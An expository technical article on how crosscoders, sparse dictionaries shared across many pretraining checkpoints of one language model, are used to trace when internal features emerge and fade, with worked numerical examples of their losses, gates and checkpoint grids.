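# Crosscoders trained jointly on many pretraining checkpoints of one language model

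## Why one dictionary is trained for all checkpoints

A crosscoder is a tool from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. It rebuilds the internal activity of several networks at once from a single list of learned units, only a few of which are active at any moment. If the networks are copies of one language model from different points in its training, the crosscoder shows which internal representations existed from the start, which appeared later and when, and which faded. Researchers first used crosscoders this way in September 2025.

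### Pretraining and its checkpoints

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining is the long first stage of its training. The model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, start at random values. At each step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The algorithm does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at a known step.

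Developers usually publish only the final checkpoint. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a family of models for studying training itself. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints. The first is from step 0, before any training. Ten more follow at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then there is one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Some later papers date events by step and others by tokens. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 is roughly 2 billion tokens and the whole run is about 300 billion. According to *Pythia*, the GPT-Neo models offered 30 checkpoints at the time and Meta's OPT models two.

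OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the other main source of checkpoints. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) published models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, along with their training data, code, logs and hundreds of checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the successors, which have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and thousands of checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also uses OLMo-3 and two models from the LLM360 project, Crystal and Amber. Pythia is still useful for studying the very beginning of training because its early checkpoints are closely spaced, but OLMo's longer runs are better for studying what a model retains.

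### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

These models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about that token so far. The list has 768 entries in Pythia-160M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry may be large in many unrelated contexts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activation vectors that correspond to features, which are properties of the text that the model represents. A direction combines all the entries in fixed proportions. If a model represents "plural noun" as a direction, its activation vectors extend further along that direction when the token is a plural noun.

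A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and text has far more properties than that. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are not all perpendicular. For example, a plane can hold three feature directions at 120 degrees to one another, with each feature measured by how far the vector extends along its direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero gives the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half its real strength. The arrangement causes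 little error as long as few features occur at once, and most properties of text are absent from most tokens.

On this view an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the list. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector x into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation x̂:

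f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a unit of the dictionary, and there are usually many times more latents than dimensions. Latent i has its own decoder vector Dᵢ, a column of D, and contributes fᵢDᵢ to the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖Dᵢ‖

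over a large sample of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges every active latent for the length of its contribution, which pushes most latents to zero on most tokens, and the constant λ sets how much error is acceptable in return for fewer active latents. The factor ‖Dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder vector, closes a loophole. Without it the SAE could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, and so pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction. Other designs enforce sparsity more directly: a top-k SAE, for instance, keeps only the k largest activations for each token.

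This objective does not refer to meaning, so a latent may not correspond to a feature of the model. Researchers have to check, usually by reading the passages on which the latent is most active. Before that, they check whether the dictionary reproduces the activations. Four measures are standard. Most of the examples below come from *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026), which fitted a dictionary of 16,384 latents to three checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The figures for explained variance are invented.

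| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Average number of latents active per token | 215 of 16,384, or 1.3% |
| Explained variance | Share of the variance in the original vectors that the reconstruction reproduces | Mean squared distance from the average vector 200, mean squared error 30: 1 − 30/200 = 85% |
| Added loss | Rise in the model's cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces its activations | 0.54 nats at the final checkpoint |
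| Dead latents | Latents that never activate on the evaluation text | 19 of 16,384, or 0.1% |

A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. An added loss of 0.54 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls, on geometric average, to 58% of what it was. A reconstruction can explain most of the variance and still add a lot of loss, because explained variance weights all directions equally, while the model's predictions may depend heavily on a component that makes up very little of the vector.

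### Why separate dictionaries do not line up

Suppose a researcher trains a separate SAE on each of 32 checkpoints and wants to know when latent 512 of the last SAE first appeared. Looking up latent 512 in the earlier SAEs won't help. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that latents have no inherent order, because an SAE computes the same function if its encoder rows and decoder columns are shuffled together. Which latent ends up at number 512 depends on the random initialization.

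Matching can correct for differences in order, but separately trained dictionaries also contain different latents. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of two sets of latents with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose used it to compare two SAEs of 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but with different random seeds. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). By this test, 42% of latents were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Not all the unmatched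 latents were meaningless. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with responded to single characters inside longer words.

These percentages depend on how the SAEs are trained. Paulo and Belrose used top-k SAEs, and found more overlap between SAEs trained with a penalty like the one above. Earlier work on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries of that kind, had reported more than 90%. Longer training raises the overlap and larger dictionaries lower it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent is to have a similar counterpart under another seed. The stable latents carried most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface forms. Together, though,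 they covered low-dimensional regions that recur from seed to seed, and each dictionary divided those regions up differently.

Careful matching might therefore lose mainly minor latents. This is still a problem for a developmental history, because a latent with no match at the previous checkpoint looks the same as one the model has just learned. The experiments on seeds also held the language model fixed, whereas it changes between checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that most directions in Pythia-160M turn so sharply around step 1,000 that the directions before and after are nearly perpendicular. Matching by decoder direction would therefore tend to fail when the model is learning a great deal.

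Two groups have worked around the problem without a joint dictionary. One of them, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched latents by when they fire instead of by their directions. They accepted a pair if the two latents' activations on 20,000 token positions had a correlation of at least 0.5. This method can match latents even if their directions rotate between checkpoints, but an unmatched latent still counts as a birth or a death, whatever the reason the match failed. In Pythia-160M, 51 chains of matches were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. It is hard to tell from the matching alone how much this small number is due to the model and how much to refitting the dictionary at each checkpoint.

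The other route is to start each checkpoint's SAE from the finished SAE of the previous checkpoint, as *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does. Latents then keep their numbers across checkpoints, and the later SAEs need less than a twentieth of the training. Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that, under suitable assumptions, one training step changes the activations by less than some small ε. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and over that interval the same argument only guarantees a change below 1,000ε. A latent can also change meaning while keeping its number. Xu and colleagues observed such shifts during training, and in these cases the model may have changed how it uses a direction, or the SAE may have reused the latent for a different feature.

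### One code for all checkpoints

Crosscoders were developed to address a related problem. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so a feature that one layer produces can persist through many later ones, and separate SAEs will learn it again at each layer. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained one dictionary on all the layers of an 18-layer model together. They noted that one could in theory train separate SAEs and group similar latents afterwards, but that randomness in SAE training makes this hard in practice. A crosscoder learns the grouping during training. They then applied the same idea to two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Of a million latents, between four and five thousand were specific to each model. They added that the method could be applied to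 more than two models, limited only by the computation required.

A joint crosscoder for pretraining is trained on activations from many checkpoints of one model. Each checkpoint processes the same text, so with 32 checkpoints, every token has 32 activation vectors from the same layer. The encoder maps all 32 vectors to one code, a single list of latent activations for that token, and each checkpoint has its own decoder that reconstructs its vector from the code. Each latent therefore has one activation per token and 32 decoder vectors. Because the checkpoints share the same latents, there is no need to match latents across checkpoints after training.

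As an invented example, suppose latent 512 responds to plural nouns and has activation 2 on the word "keys". If its decoder vector has length 0.05 at step 256, 0.6 at step 2,000 and 1 at step 143,000, it contributes vectors of length 0.1, 1.2 and 2 to the three reconstructions. All checkpoints share the same code, so every change over training appears in the decoders. If a checkpoint does not represent plural nouns, a long decoder vector would worsen its reconstruction and add to the sparsity penalty, so training the crosscoder shrinks that vector towards zero.

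With one dictionary, a latent also counts as the same across checkpoints if it is active on the same data, even if its direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that treated a feature as the same if it kept the same direction. The crosscoder's definition suits pretraining well because directions turn sharply near step 1,000. It is still a convention, and it fits less well when a concept gradually comes to cover different tokens. Latent numbers are shared only within one dictionary, so latent 512 need not match latent 512 in a crosscoder trained from another seed. The choice of seed can also affect the dates researchers assign to features.

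Two groups independently trained crosscoders across pretraining checkpoints in September 2025. Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints for the 160M and 6.9B models, with up to 98,304 latents for a layer of 768 dimensions. This gives a fairly continuous timeline for a single model family. Bayazit and colleagues argue that separately trained SAEs "preclude direct feature comparisons" across training. They compared two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen around jumps in performance or changes in the activations, for 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. Their study covers a wider range of models at a lower time resolution.

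In *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), He, Shen and colleagues applied the method to weights instead of activations. They fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into a score for each vocabulary token, in three sizes of Pythia and in OLMo-2-7B. Each token has its own row in this matrix, so rows from different checkpoints can be matched by token, just as activation vectors can be matched by position in a text. They used a joint dictionary for the usual reason that separately trained SAEs number their features independently, and matching those features afterwards is error-prone.

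## Choosing the checkpoints, the layer and the text

Researchers have to choose the checkpoints, the layer and the text before they train a joint crosscoder, and it can only describe what they chose. The choice of checkpoints limits how precisely they can date a latent. They can't use every checkpoint, because memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The two groups that work with activations chose very different checkpoints.

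### A dense grid

Ge and colleagues used all 20 Pythia checkpoints from before step 10,000 and another 12 spread over the remaining 93% of the run. Each step is about 2.1 million tokens, so step 10,000 comes after about 21 billion tokens. A paper by He and colleagues uses 32 Pythia checkpoints in the same pattern and lists the individual steps.

| Checkpoints | Number | Gap from the previous checkpoint | Tokens in that gap |
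|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512 | 11 | 1 to 256 steps | 2 million to 0.5 billion |
| Steps 1,000 to 9,000 | 9 | 488 to 1,000 steps | 1 to 2.1 billion |
| Steps 14,000 to 34,000 | 4 | 5,000 to 7,000 steps | 10 to 15 billion |
| Steps 47,000 to 143,000 | 8 | 13,000 to 14,000 steps | 27 to 29 billion |

A latent's onset is the first checkpoint at which its decoder norm, the length of its decoder vector, passes a chosen threshold. If the onset is step 61,000 and the previous checkpoint is step 47,000, the norm crossed the threshold between those two steps. That window is almost a tenth of the whole run, and no analysis of these checkpoints can narrow it or detect a latent whose norm rose and fell again within it.

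The early gaps contain far less text, but the model also changes much faster there. Most latents that emerge during training begin to form around step 1,000, and the nearest checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Pythia has no checkpoints between these, so choosing different ones would not help. For example, learning-rate warmup, the opening phase when the training algorithm gradually increases the size of its updates, ends at step 1,430. If a latent has its onset at step 2,000, the checkpoints cannot show whether it formed before or after that phase ended.

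There is more room to add checkpoints late in training, where 122 of Pythia's remain unused. He et al. used eight of these, from step 10,000 to step 123,000, to check for sudden changes in the wide gaps between the checkpoints their dictionary was trained on. Their dictionary covers the readout, not activations. For each omitted checkpoint, they interpolated an encoder and decoder from those of its two neighbours. In Pythia-160M, the explained variance at all eight was within 0.011 of the dictionary's value on its training checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, interpolation worked about as well at six of the eight, and the two exceptions lie on either side of an anomalous checkpoint at step 116,000. The readout therefore seems to change fairly smoothly across most of the late gaps. The test doesn't cover the first 10,000 steps, and it could miss a brief change in a single latent because it measures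 only average fit.

Uneven spacing also affects any statistic that counts checkpoints. Ge and colleagues define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. A latent present from step 1,000 to step 9,000 has a lifetime of nine checkpoints, and so does one present from step 34,000 to the end of training, although the first lasts 8,000 steps and the second 109,000.

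The checkpoint grid affects which latents the crosscoder learns. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over checkpoints, and 20 of the 32 terms in that sum come from the first 7% of the run. He et al. found a large effect of the grid in the readout of Pythia-1B. With all 32 checkpoints, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. The exact numbers may not carry over to activations, but the share of latents that fade early depends on how many early checkpoints the dictionary has to reconstruct.

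*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses a similar number of checkpoints, 27 from Pythia, with one every 10,000 steps from step 3,000 onwards. Its checkpoints late in training are therefore closer together than those of Ge and colleagues, but it has only two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, where they have nine.

### Pairs and triplets at turning points

Bayazit and colleagues used two signals to find when a model changed. One was accuracy on subject–verb agreement, where the model should give a higher probability to "have" than to "has" after "The octopi", and guessing gives 50%. The other was the cosine similarity between the middle-layer activations of each pair of checkpoints on the same sentences.

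| Model | Checkpoints chosen, in tokens | What happens around them | Share of the run in the last gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B | Accuracy rises from about 50% to above 90% between 128M and 4B, with irregular plurals improving before sentences with distracting clauses | 99% |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T | Accuracy jumps by 2B and mostly levels off after 33B, while activations keep changing | 99% |
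| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B | Accuracy jumps by 6B, more in some languages than in others, and levels off after 55B | 84% |

The Pythia labels are based on 2 million tokens per step, so "1B" is step 512, "4B" is step 2,000, and "286B" is the final checkpoint at step 143,000, which other papers report as 300 billion tokens. For each model, Bayazit and colleagues trained one crosscoder on each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and one on the last three checkpoints, giving four separate dictionaries.

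Such small crosscoders need little enough compute to train with three random seeds on three families of models, and their checkpoints are concentrated in the period when the model learns the task. But researchers have to know beforehand which moments are interesting. Subject–verb agreement improves early in Pythia, but other abilities develop later. Ge and colleagues found that induction features, which respond to repeated sequences and help the model copy what came next, mostly appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in Pythia-6.9B. If Pythia-1B follows a similar schedule, that whole period falls between the "4B" and "286B" checkpoints. A triplet would show that the features are new at the end of training, but not whether they appeared suddenly or developed over tens of thousands of steps.

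A dense grid also shows changes that later reverse. In the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues, latents that exist from initialization weaken abruptly around step 128 and then recover. Comparing only the pair "128M" and "1B", which are steps 64 and 512, could easily miss the dip.

Accuracy can also lag behind changes in a model's representations. He et al. found that by step 512 the final hidden states of Pythia-6.9B already encode whether a subject is singular or plural, while the model still chooses between verb forms at chance. Someone who picks checkpoints by accuracy alone might therefore start after the representation has formed. Comparing activations directly reduces this risk, although average similarity may barely change when only a few new features appear. Bayazit et al. acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose, and they used the pairs to check their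 findings from the triplets.

### What the OLMo releases allow

The checkpoints that developers publish restrict the choice further. Bayazit and colleagues preferred the first generation of OLMo-1B to OLMo-2-1B because it has more frequent checkpoints. They used a version from July 2024. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for that version in its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024). In the original release of OLMo-2-1B, the first four checkpoints, starting at step 0, are 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens) apart.

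A supplementary release, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, now fills much of this gap. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 checkpoints from it, one every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. Ai2 produced these checkpoints by restarting training from the original step-0 weights, but training is not fully deterministic, so they come from a slightly different run. If a crosscoder combined them with later checkpoints from the original run, some of the apparent changes at the join could come from switching runs.

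Ai2 advertises checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps for the OLMo 2 family. The 7B model has some extra checkpoints near the start, and He and colleagues used the ones at steps 150, 600, 700, 850 and 900. These are closer together just before step 1,000 than Pythia's checkpoints, but their selection omits step 0.

Olmo 3 7B is better suited to studying later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes checkpoints roughly every 4 billion tokens throughout its run of more than a million steps. But He and colleagues rejected Olmo 3 for their purpose because its main training stage has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. Each step covers about 4.2 million tokens, so by its first checkpoint after initialization the model has processed as much text as Pythia has at step 2,000. If representations form after a similar amount of text in both models, Olmo 3's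 checkpoints miss the most eventful part of training. Other open models have checkpoints even further apart. Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, has one about every 210 billion tokens, more than two thirds of Pythia's entire run.

### The layer

Most crosscoders of this kind are trained on activations from a layer near the middle of the model. Ge and colleagues chose layer 6 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 16 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. Bayazit and colleagues chose layer 8 of 16 in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and layer 12 of 24 in BLOOM-1B. They cite earlier research that found more abstract linguistic information in the middle layers, while the first layers mainly processed the input and the last layers prepared the prediction.

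To see how much the choice of layer matters, Ge and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder on each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, with 24,576 latents per layer. They plotted the decoder norms of 50 random latents from each crosscoder. Most middle layers looked like layer 6, with some latents present from the start and many others emerging around step 1,000. But in layers 0 and 1, most latents existed from initialization. They connect this with evidence that early layers mostly represent simple properties, especially the identity of single tokens.

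At step 0, the activations already differ between tokens, because each vocabulary token has its own random vector, which enters the residual stream before the first layer. A latent that responds to one token can therefore help reconstruct an untrained model's activations, and it will stay useful if later checkpoints also represent that token. Its presence at step 0 does not mean that the model had learned anything about language.

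The date when a feature appears in one layer applies only to that layer. If a model computes a property in layer 9 early in training and in layer 5 later, a crosscoder on layer 6 will show the property as new only when the computation moves. Bayazit and colleagues found that Hindi and Arabic shared fewer important latents with the other languages in BLOOM's middle layer, and they recommend checking whether this also holds in other layers.

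### The text

The crosscoder also needs a sample of text to run through every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a broad public collection, although Pythia was trained on a different one, the Pile. Bayazit and colleagues used 400 million tokens per model and tried to match the original training data, sampling from the Pile for Pythia and from Dolma for OLMo.

A mismatch mainly affects which latents exist. A latent for something that never occurs in the crosscoder's sample does not reduce the training loss, and a latent for something very rare reduces it only slightly. A property that appears once in a million tokens occurs only 800 times in the larger sample and 400 times in the smaller one. The Pile, for instance, contains a large collection of US court opinions and SlimPajama has no comparable component, so Pythia may well have developed features for legal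 citations that a crosscoder trained on SlimPajama would miss. The order in which the remaining latents appear is probably less affected, because all checkpoints process the same text.

Matching the training data may also have a disadvantage. The final checkpoint has been trained on passages that an early checkpoint had not, so a few late latents might reflect memorization of specific passages instead of a general property. Neither group compared two collections of text on the same model, so the size of either effect is unknown.

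For BLOOM, the crosscoder's training text only approximately matches the model's pretraining data. That data is scattered across many repositories, so Bayazit and colleagues took text from mC4, a multilingual web collection, and copied the proportions of BLOOM's ten most common languages. The sample is 35% English (about 140 million tokens), 5% Arabic (about 20 million) and 2% Hindi (about 8 million). They suggest that Hindi and Arabic share fewer latents with the other languages because their agreement rules are more complex. The small samples may also have contributed, since the crosscoder had much less text from which to learn how BLOOM represents these two languages.

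## The shared encoder, the separate decoders and the sparsity penalty

A joint crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each checkpoint, and all checkpoints share a single code. Ge et al. and Bayazit et al. both take this design from Lindsey et al., but differ in how they decide which latents are active and how they penalise active latents. Both choices affect how closely the decoder norms follow what the model represents.

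### From many activations to one code and back

For one token, let xₜ be the activation vector at checkpoint t. Multiplying it by that checkpoint's encoder matrix Eₜ gives one number per latent. The crosscoder adds these numbers up over all checkpoints and adds a constant vector b:

z = Σₜ Eₜxₜ + b

The entries of z are the pre-activations. An activation function then sets many of them to zero, which leaves the code f. In the simplest design this function is ReLU:

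f = ReLU(z)

Each checkpoint's decoder then rebuilds that checkpoint's activation vector from the code:

x̂ₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

| Symbol | Meaning | One per checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| xₜ, x̂ₜ | Activation vector and its reconstruction | Yes |
| Eₜ | Encoder matrix, with one row per latent | Yes |
| b | Encoder bias, with one entry per latent | No |
| z, f | Pre-activations and code, with one entry per latent | No |
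| Dₜ | Decoder matrix; its column Dₜᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i | Yes |
| cₜ | Decoder bias, a constant vector | Yes |

In an invented example, a crosscoder trained on three checkpoints has a latent for past-tense verbs. On the word "walked", the encoders for steps 256, 2,000 and 143,000 contribute 0.1, 0.7 and 1.4, and the bias is −0.2, so the pre-activation is 0.1 + 0.7 + 1.4 − 0.2 = 2. Most of it comes from the final checkpoint, but all three decoders receive the same value. An active latent is therefore no evidence that the model already had the feature at step 256, which only the decoder vector for that step can show.

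Lindsey and colleagues call this design acausal because every encoder contributes to every reconstruction. They also tried a "weakly causal" version for layers, in which each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. It needed three to four times as many latents to reach the same performance. Both checkpoint studies use the acausal design, so the latent values used to reconstruct an early checkpoint's activations depend partly on much later checkpoints.

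### Why the penalty includes the decoder norms

Training adjusts the encoders, decoders and biases to minimise this loss, averaged over many tokens:

L = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ‖Dₜᵢ‖

This is the loss of an ordinary SAE with both terms summed over the checkpoints. The second term is an L1 penalty on fᵢ‖Dₜᵢ‖, the length of the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction at checkpoint t. The penalty on each latent at each checkpoint grows in proportion to this length.

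As in an ordinary SAE, including the decoder norm in the sparsity penalty prevents training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling a latent. In a crosscoder, each latent's decoder norm also adds to the penalty separately at each checkpoint, which pushes the norm towards zero at checkpoints where the latent is not needed.

If the early checkpoint contains no trace of the feature, the reconstruction error alone is enough to drive the norm to zero. The penalty matters more when there is a faint trace. Suppose the latent's activation is 1 whenever it is active, and the decoder vector that would minimise the error has length s. A vector of length n in the same direction then costs

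(s − n)² + λn

The loss is lowest at length s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, training shortens every decoder vector by 0.2 and sets to zero any that would otherwise be shorter than 0.2. A latent whose best-fitting lengths are 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a late one ends up with lengths of 0 and 0.8, so it looks absent from the early checkpoint. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the L1 loss can make a concept that two models share look specific to one of them.

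### Summing the norms or combining them

Lindsey and colleagues considered another penalty, which treats a latent's decoder vectors at all the sources as one long vector and charges for its length:

λ Σᵢ fᵢ √(Σₜ ‖Dₜᵢ‖²)

When a latent already has a large decoder vector at one checkpoint, a penalty on the combined norm does less to remove small vectors at other checkpoints than a penalty on the sum of norms. For example, if the latent has a decoder vector of length 1 at a late checkpoint, adding one of length 0.1 at an early checkpoint raises the sum of norms from 1 to 1.1, but raises the combined norm only from 1 to about 1.005.

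| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting length without a penalty | 0.1 | 1 |
| Length under the sum of norms, λ = 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Length under the combined norm, λ = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

In this small example, the combined norm keeps the ratio between the checkpoints, while the sum exaggerates the contrast. But the combined norm also penalizes one latent used at many checkpoints less than separate latents used at one checkpoint each. A latent with norm 1 at all 32 checkpoints has a combined norm of √32, or about 5.7, while 32 latents that each have norm 1 at a single checkpoint have combined norms that total 32. Under the sum, the total is 32 in both cases. With the combined norm, the crosscoder could therefore reduce the penalty by merging loosely related features from different checkpoints.

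Lindsey and colleagues consider the combined norm preferable when there is no need to find source-specific latents or compare the loss with that of separate SAEs. It gives a better trade-off between squared error and the number of latents active across all the sources. In all their experiments, however, they used the sum of the per-source norms, and both checkpoint studies also penalize each latent separately for each checkpoint.

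Under the sum, the limited size of the dictionary encourages shared latents. Ge and colleagues point out that splitting one concept over several latents uses space that could have lowered the reconstruction error elsewhere. The limited space also discourages latents that serve only a few checkpoints, since they reduce the error in fewer places. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a remedy for comparisons between two models, which is to set aside a few latents as shared and lower their sparsity penalty. This made the model-specific latents easier to interpret. The two checkpoint studies treat all latents alike in their losses.

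Bayazit and colleagues use the ReLU and L1 penalty given above, but their description leaves the balance between the reconstruction error and the penalty slightly unclear. Their text describes averaging the error over checkpoints and summing the penalty, while their equation sums both and omits λ, which they list as 2 in their settings. With three checkpoints, averaging the error instead of summing it would triple the penalty's relative weight. Anyone repeating their experiment would need to settle this before using the same λ.

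### A separate gate at each checkpoint

Ge and colleagues replaced both the ReLU and the L1 penalty because, in their view, this standard pair produces many weak activations that are mostly noise. With a ReLU, a latent is active whenever its pre-activation is above zero, however small its contribution. A JumpReLU instead has a learned threshold θᵢ for each latent. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

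Applied to the pre-activation alone, such a threshold would make a latent active at every checkpoint or at none. Ge and colleagues therefore multiply the pre-activation by the decoder norm before comparing it with the threshold. The activation of latent i at checkpoint t becomes

fₜᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ‖Dₜᵢ‖ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The pre-activation is still shared, but the gate can be open at one checkpoint and closed at another. For the past-tense latent, the pre-activation is 2. Suppose its threshold is 0.5 and its decoder norms at the three checkpoints are 0.02, 0.4 and 1.0:

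| | Step 256 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Contribution (2 × decoder norm) | 0.04 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Gate, with threshold 0.5 | Off | On | On |
| Length added to the reconstruction | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Pre-activation needed to open the gate | 25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

With a ReLU, the latent would count as active at all three checkpoints and would add a vector of length 0.04 at step 256. The gate makes it inactive at step 256, so L0, the average number of latents active per token, can differ between checkpoints that share a dictionary.

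The last row of the table shows how the decoder norm affects the gate. A latent with a very small decoder norm at one checkpoint can still activate there, but only if its pre-activation is unusually high. Ge and colleagues chose this design to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive at some checkpoints, and report that it considerably improves the crosscoder's performance.

With the gate, however, latents that are effectively absent from a checkpoint keep a small positive decoder norm there instead of falling to zero. This is probably because once the gate is closed on every token, the decoder vector affects neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so training no longer shortens it. A norm of 0.02 should therefore not count as a weak form of the feature. He and colleagues, who use the same gate for the readout, check how often a latent is active as well as its norm.

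Ordinary gradients can't train the thresholds because the gate switches abruptly, so a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on the loss. Ge and colleagues instead used straight-through estimation, which substitutes an approximate gradient. This can raise the thresholds too fast, so they gave the thresholds a lower learning rate than the rest of the crosscoder.

### Penalising how often a latent is active

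A sparsity penalty is meant to keep the number of active latents small. Gradient-based training cannot minimise this directly because the number changes in jumps, so researchers use a smooth substitute. The L1 penalty is a crude substitute because it is 50 times as large for a contribution of 2.0 as for one of 0.04, although each counts as one active latent. It also keeps shrinking strong contributions, so it shortens decoder vectors that the reconstruction needs.

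Ge and colleagues apply the function tanh to each contribution. For small values, tanh(u) is close to u, and for large values it levels off at 1. It maps a contribution of 0.8 to 0.66, one of 2.0 to 0.96, and one of 4.0 to 0.999. At 2.0, the penalty pushes the decoder vector to become shorter only about 7% as strongly as an L1 penalty with the same coefficient would. For weak contributions that pass the gate, the push is nearly as strong as under L1. The tanh penalty should therefore shorten established decoder vectors much less than L1 does, while still discouraging small contributions where a latent is not needed.

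Averaging these costs over a batch of tokens gives a smooth estimate of how often latent i is active at checkpoint t:

ωₜᵢ = average over the batch of tanh(fₜᵢ‖Dₜᵢ‖)

The full penalty adds a quadratic term:

λ Σₜ Σᵢ ωₜᵢ(1 + ωₜᵢ/ω₀)

The constant ω₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term equals the basic penalty. He et al. set the corresponding constant to 0.01. With that value, the penalty for each use of a latent that contributes strongly on 0.1% of tokens is 1.1 times the basic penalty. It rises to twice the basic penalty at 1% of tokens and 11 times at 10%.

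The extra penalty discourages latents that are active on a large share of the text, which often have no clear meaning. But it also applies to latents for properties that are common, such as punctuation. The crosscoder can reduce the penalty by splitting such a property among several latents that are each active less often. Ge and colleagues observed occasional splitting among highly active latents, although they attribute it to subtle differences in when those latents are active.

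He and colleagues average the frequency over all checkpoints before applying the quadratic term, although they describe their penalty as the same as Ge and colleagues'. Suppose a latent makes strong contributions on 32% of the inputs at one of 32 checkpoints and none at the others. With ω₀ = 0.01, the quadratic term in Ge and colleagues' formula multiplies the latent's penalty by 33. In He and colleagues' version, the average frequency is 1%, so the multiplier is 2. Their version therefore puts a much smaller penalty on latents that are frequent for only a short part of training.

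### The overall height of a trajectory is arbitrary

Multiplying the past-tense latent's encoder rows and bias by 10 and dividing all its decoder vectors by 10 leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Its pre-activation on "walked" rises from 2 to 20, and its decoder norms fall from 0.02, 0.4 and 1.0 to 0.002, 0.04 and 0.1, so its contributions are still 0.04, 0.8 and 2.0.

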